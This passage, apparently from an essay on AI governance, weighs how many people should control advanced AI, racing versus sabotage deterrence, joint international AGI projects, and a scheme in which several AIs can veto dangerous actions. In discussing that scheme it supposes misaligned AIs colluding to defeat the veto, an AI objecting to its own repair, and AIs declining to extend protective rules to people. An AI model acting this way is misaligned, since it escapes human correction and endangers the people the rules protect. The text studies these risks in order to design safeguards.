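Spreading power among more people is also more dangerous if any one of them could destroy everything. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million might do so. If the bodhisattva model includes such people, having many more than 10,000 holders of power becomes harmful. This is the problem of attack and defence again, though Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage.

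Forethought concludes that the best number of people is roughly 10,000 to one million, if they differ from one another about as much as people chosen at random. The author says the result depends on guesses and thinks the true figure is probably higher. The models leave out the unfairness of excluding others, and they measure the quality of the distant future by the author's moral view, not the safety of ordinary people in the meantime. The assumption of random differences also favours small groups, because ten conspirators from one company might be so alike that they added little to their leader's judgement.

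The number of AIs does not determine how many people control them. Elections could let a million people govern a single AI, and a dictator could command a million AIs. Forethought's argument therefore counts heavily against a singleton that answers to a handful of people, but it does not rule out every singleton. It also suggests that preventing a small group from seizing power with AI should take priority over reducing milder inequalities of power.

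### Racing to build the only AI

Hendrycks and colleagues object to what they call the monopoly strategy, which is trying to build a dominant AI before anyone else does. An American advisory commission proposed a version of it in November 2024, when it recommended a project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would not wait for such a project to succeed. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of their AI, and it would be at their mercy if the AI stayed aligned with the American government's wishes.

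A race also encourages people to accept risks they would otherwise reject. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The single AI in the table above has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, which is about 67,000 times Compton's limit.

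One proposal is for states to deter any bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, objects that governments cannot observe a rival's progress as reliably as this requires. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The most serious difficulty may be time. If AI systems could turn themselves into a superintelligence within days or weeks, as the critic David Abecassis thinks possible, rivals might learn of the danger too late.

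Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts put this process at months to years, and that states could draw the line at an earlier stage of development if it proved faster. They accept that poor information could lead a state to attack too soon, but they blame this on the race, which would frighten rivals with or without a deterrence policy. Their argument is persuasive about why rivals would be afraid but less so about why one would attack, since a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel pressure to carry it out on weak evidence.

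If deterrence works, it also stops a well-meaning state from building a singleton alone, because rivals cannot tell a benevolent project from a hostile one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff gives states time to agree on inspections and then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. They do not want the standoff to last for decades.

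### Several AIs under common rules

A joint AGI project between governments would combine the strength of a singleton with some of the restraints of a concert. *AGI and World Government*, part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), leans towards a coalition of democracies, so that the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. The arrangement would expire after some years, and the members would then have to negotiate a new one. Intelsat, the international organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites, began with a temporary arrangement of this kind. An expiry date would make it less likely that one set of values became permanent, provided that nobody had gained enough power by then to ignore it.

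Forethought would give each member a fixed share of the votes. If every country had an equal vote, each person in about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. Giving every person an equal vote would reward whichever country increased its population fastest, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Fixed shares avoid both problems, but they could become very unfair as populations changed.

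Countries outside the coalition would have no vote, like the small states that obeyed the Concert of Europe. Forethought defends excluding them partly by counting how many people are represented. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies that number by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. But only the second step would give people in the excluded countries a vote. Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their independence. Cracow also had assurances, but its three protectors agreed to break them.

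Another design would keep several AIs but put them under common rules. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let states stop one another's AI projects. The same idea could apply to the AIs themselves. Suppose five AIs review every dangerous action and any one of them can veto it. If each has a 0.8 probability of being aligned and their flaws are independent, there is a 99.97 per cent chance that at least one aligned AI can object. The rules would thus give people much of the safety they would have if defence were easy, even if attack were actually easier.

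This protection depends on the AIs not colluding and on people being able to enforce an objection, for example by cutting off power to the computers. The veto would also let a misaligned AI block useful actions, and at least one of the five would be misaligned 67 per cent of the time. A similar veto in Poland's parliament helped leave that country defenceless. To work, the rule would need to limit the veto to actions that could do irreversible harm, and to keep an AI from objecting to its own repair.

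Common rules can create a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. He describes a moral code whose followers favour one another, so everyone else benefits from joining. If enough powerful agents adopted and could enforce such a code, they would act together at the highest level even though no single machine ruled. The weak African states that agreed to keep their colonial borders upheld that rule partly in this way, but each of them needed its protection. Powerful AIs might need protection only from one another, and then nothing would oblige them to extend the rule to people.

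People would therefore need a role in the arrangement that the AIs and their owners could not simply take away. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the world's computing power, which only that citizen could use or rent out. People could then withhold computing power much as workers can now withhold labour. The keys would protect them as long as AIs needed that computing power and nobody could build more that worked without the keys.
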